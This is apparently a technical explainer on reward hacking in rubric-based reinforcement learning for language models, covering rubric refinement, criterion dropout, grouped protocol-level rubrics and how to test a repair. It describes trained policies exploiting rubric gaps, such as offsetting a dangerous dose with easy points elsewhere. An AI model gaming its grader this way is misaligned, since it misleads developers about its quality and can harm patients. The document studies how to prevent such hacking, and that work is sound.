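A reward model can separate good responses from bad ones and still fail to rank the best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors at the top do most of the harm. If training maximises the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal result is

probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

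where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential gives the highest-scoring responses most of the weight. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. After training, the top tenth of responses makes up 63% of the policy's output and the bottom half makes up less than 1%.

A faulty reward model that ranks the better half of the responses in reverse order would put 75% of random pairs in the right order, and so would one that does this to the worse half. According to the paper's formula, a policy that starts with an average true quality of 0.50 would reach 0.60 with the first model and 0.90 with the second, which is also what perfect rewards would give. This helps explain why accuracy over all pairs is a poor guide to training, although a real GRPO run only approximates the ideal policy.

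The repair is to show a language model two excellent responses from stronger models, ask what distinguishes them, and add the answer to the rubric. The full version repeats this in rounds, each time scoring a pool of responses with the current rubric and comparing the top two. For one medical prompt, two strong responses tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

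| How the rubric was made | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses | Policy's HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 0.291 |
| One pair of excellent responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 49.2% | 68.9% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 0.351 |

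Ties count as wrong, which is why some accuracies are below 50%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and supplied the verdicts treated as correct, so the accuracy figures partly measure its agreement with itself. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they are based on experts' criteria. In longer runs, policies trained on the refined rubrics also eventually declined, but much later than the others.

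### Dropping criteria at random

Even a good rubric becomes easier to exploit if the policy is rewarded for the same criteria at every step. Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. It removes the same criteria for every response in a group, so their rewards remain comparable. The method requires no extra judging because the judge already grades every criterion in one call.

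Qwen3 policies trained on medical prompts were tested on HealthBench-Hard, and those trained on science prompts were tested on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the test responses.

In the untreated medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

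| Policy size | Medicine: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped or made no difference in every case, and the reward on the training prompts stayed within about a point of the runs without it. But almost every figure comes from a single run. The team repeated only one, the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped, which scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains, all 3 points or less, could therefore be due to chance. The largest science gains, of 5 to 7 points, are more convincing.

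The 8B policies' best medical scores during training were also nearly the same, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. A developer who had stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have got almost the same result, so dropout is most useful when developers can't run a stronger judge often enough to find the peak.

Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria helped in the 8B medical runs, while dropping 60% lowered the score by half a point. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

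#### Criteria that repeat each other

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, they are all dropped only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears about half the time.

In the main comparison, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The largest difference, in the 4B medical runs, comes from the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

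Dropping criteria at random is risky when one of them concerns safety. In the first bicarbonate example, without the dose criterion, response B, which recommends 150 mEq, would tie with response C, which recommends 780 mEq. The paper suggests never dropping essential criteria, but the team hasn't tested this.

### Making criteria hold together

With dropout, a response can still offset a dangerous mistake with easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the harm in rubric training to this kind of compensation. Its repair, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

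For the bicarbonate question, we could group the formula with the dose (total weight 10) and leave the explanation separate (weight 4).

| Invented response | Reward from a weighted sum | Reward with grouping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: 150 mEq, with an explanation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: 150 mEq, no explanation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C: 780 mEq | 0.36 | 0 |
| D: says only that a doctor should decide | 0 | 0 |

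Response C no longer gets credit for correct arithmetic that leads to a dangerous dose. The choice of groups matters, because B and C would both get a reward of 0.36 if the dose were grouped with the explanation instead.

The study measured coverage and appropriateness in medical policies. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, and those for trained policies are averages of three runs.

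| How the criteria became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered much of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused part of the harm. In medicine, a single overall score worked as well as the rewritten rubrics and doesn't require rewriting any criteria, though it makes faults harder to diagnose. In science, the rewritten rubrics recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

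Protocol-level rubrics also recovered only about 38% of the lost appropriateness, leaving the policy well below the untrained model. The reward still adds up scores from separate groups of criteria, so a response can fail one group and earn credit from another. Putting every criterion into one group prevents this, but about two-thirds of the GRPO groups then had identical rewards and provided no training signal.

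A policy trained only to imitate the dataset's example responses, with no reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on appropriateness. But at 8 billion parameters, imitation lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 12 points. An imitation-only policy is still a useful comparison, because the best repair may be to do less reinforcement learning.

#### Rubrics that change during training

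Protocol-level rubrics suit tasks with known essential steps, but they stay fixed, which gives the policy time to learn their gaps. DR Tulu, a project that trains research agents, uses evolving rubrics, which gain new criteria during training in response to what the policy writes. These suit faults that nobody predicted, but they need extra model calls throughout training and make the reward curve harder to read because the standard keeps changing. *Rubric Armor* points out that they also adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

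GRAFT (2026) instead limits the damage after a hack has appeared. It confines what the policy learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which the developer can remove. The method depends on detecting the hacks, and its experiments used small models.

### Testing the repair

A repair needs a test on fresh deployed prompts, because the developer has already used the earlier ones to find or fix the fault. Splitting the sample at the start into separate parts for diagnosis, repair and testing reserves fresh prompts for the test. If the repair changed the reward model, the test should also include new kinds of planted errors, since the model might have learned to recognise the old ones without reasoning more deeply.

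The final judge should have had no part in the repair. A judge that wrote the rubrics will tend to favour responses that satisfy them, even if those responses omit something important. Experts should again check a sample of the final judge's verdicts.

The policy's reward on its original training tasks should stay about the same. If it falls, the repair may work only by preventing the policy from learning. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy restored appropriateness, but coverage also returned towards the untrained level.

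The comparison should use the untreated run's best checkpoint as well as its last, and it should include several training runs with different random seeds. The two repeated dropout runs differed by 3.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between runs. At that level, the developer would need nine or ten runs with the repair and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. An estimate from two runs is very rough, but it shows why one run before the repair and one after aren't enough to tell whether a small gain is real.

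Suppose a developer finds that the reward model lacks criteria for deployed prompts, so they give it generated rubrics. The results below are invented averages over several runs. The "before" column uses the best checkpoints from the runs without generated rubrics.

| Invented result | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training judge's score on the original training tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Training judge's score on fresh deployed prompts, generated rubrics | 0.52 | 0.71 |
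| Independent panel's score, same prompts and generated rubrics | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Independent panel's score, same prompts with expert rubrics | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Share of comparisons won without a rubric | 58% | 42% |
| Dosing answers with an unsafe first dose | 12% | 19% |

The repair looks successful only in the first three rows. Judge error can't explain most of that gain, because the panel also finds that the new policy satisfies the generated rubrics better. But the policy does slightly worse under expert rubrics, loses most comparisons without a rubric, and recommends unsafe doses more often. The generated rubrics probably reward a complete calculation without requiring a safe dose.

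The developer should reject this repair and go back to the best untreated checkpoint. The next attempt could add an expert criterion for a safe first dose and give credit for the calculation only if the response meets that criterion. Testing that version requires another set of fresh prompts, because the developer has now used the current set to design it.
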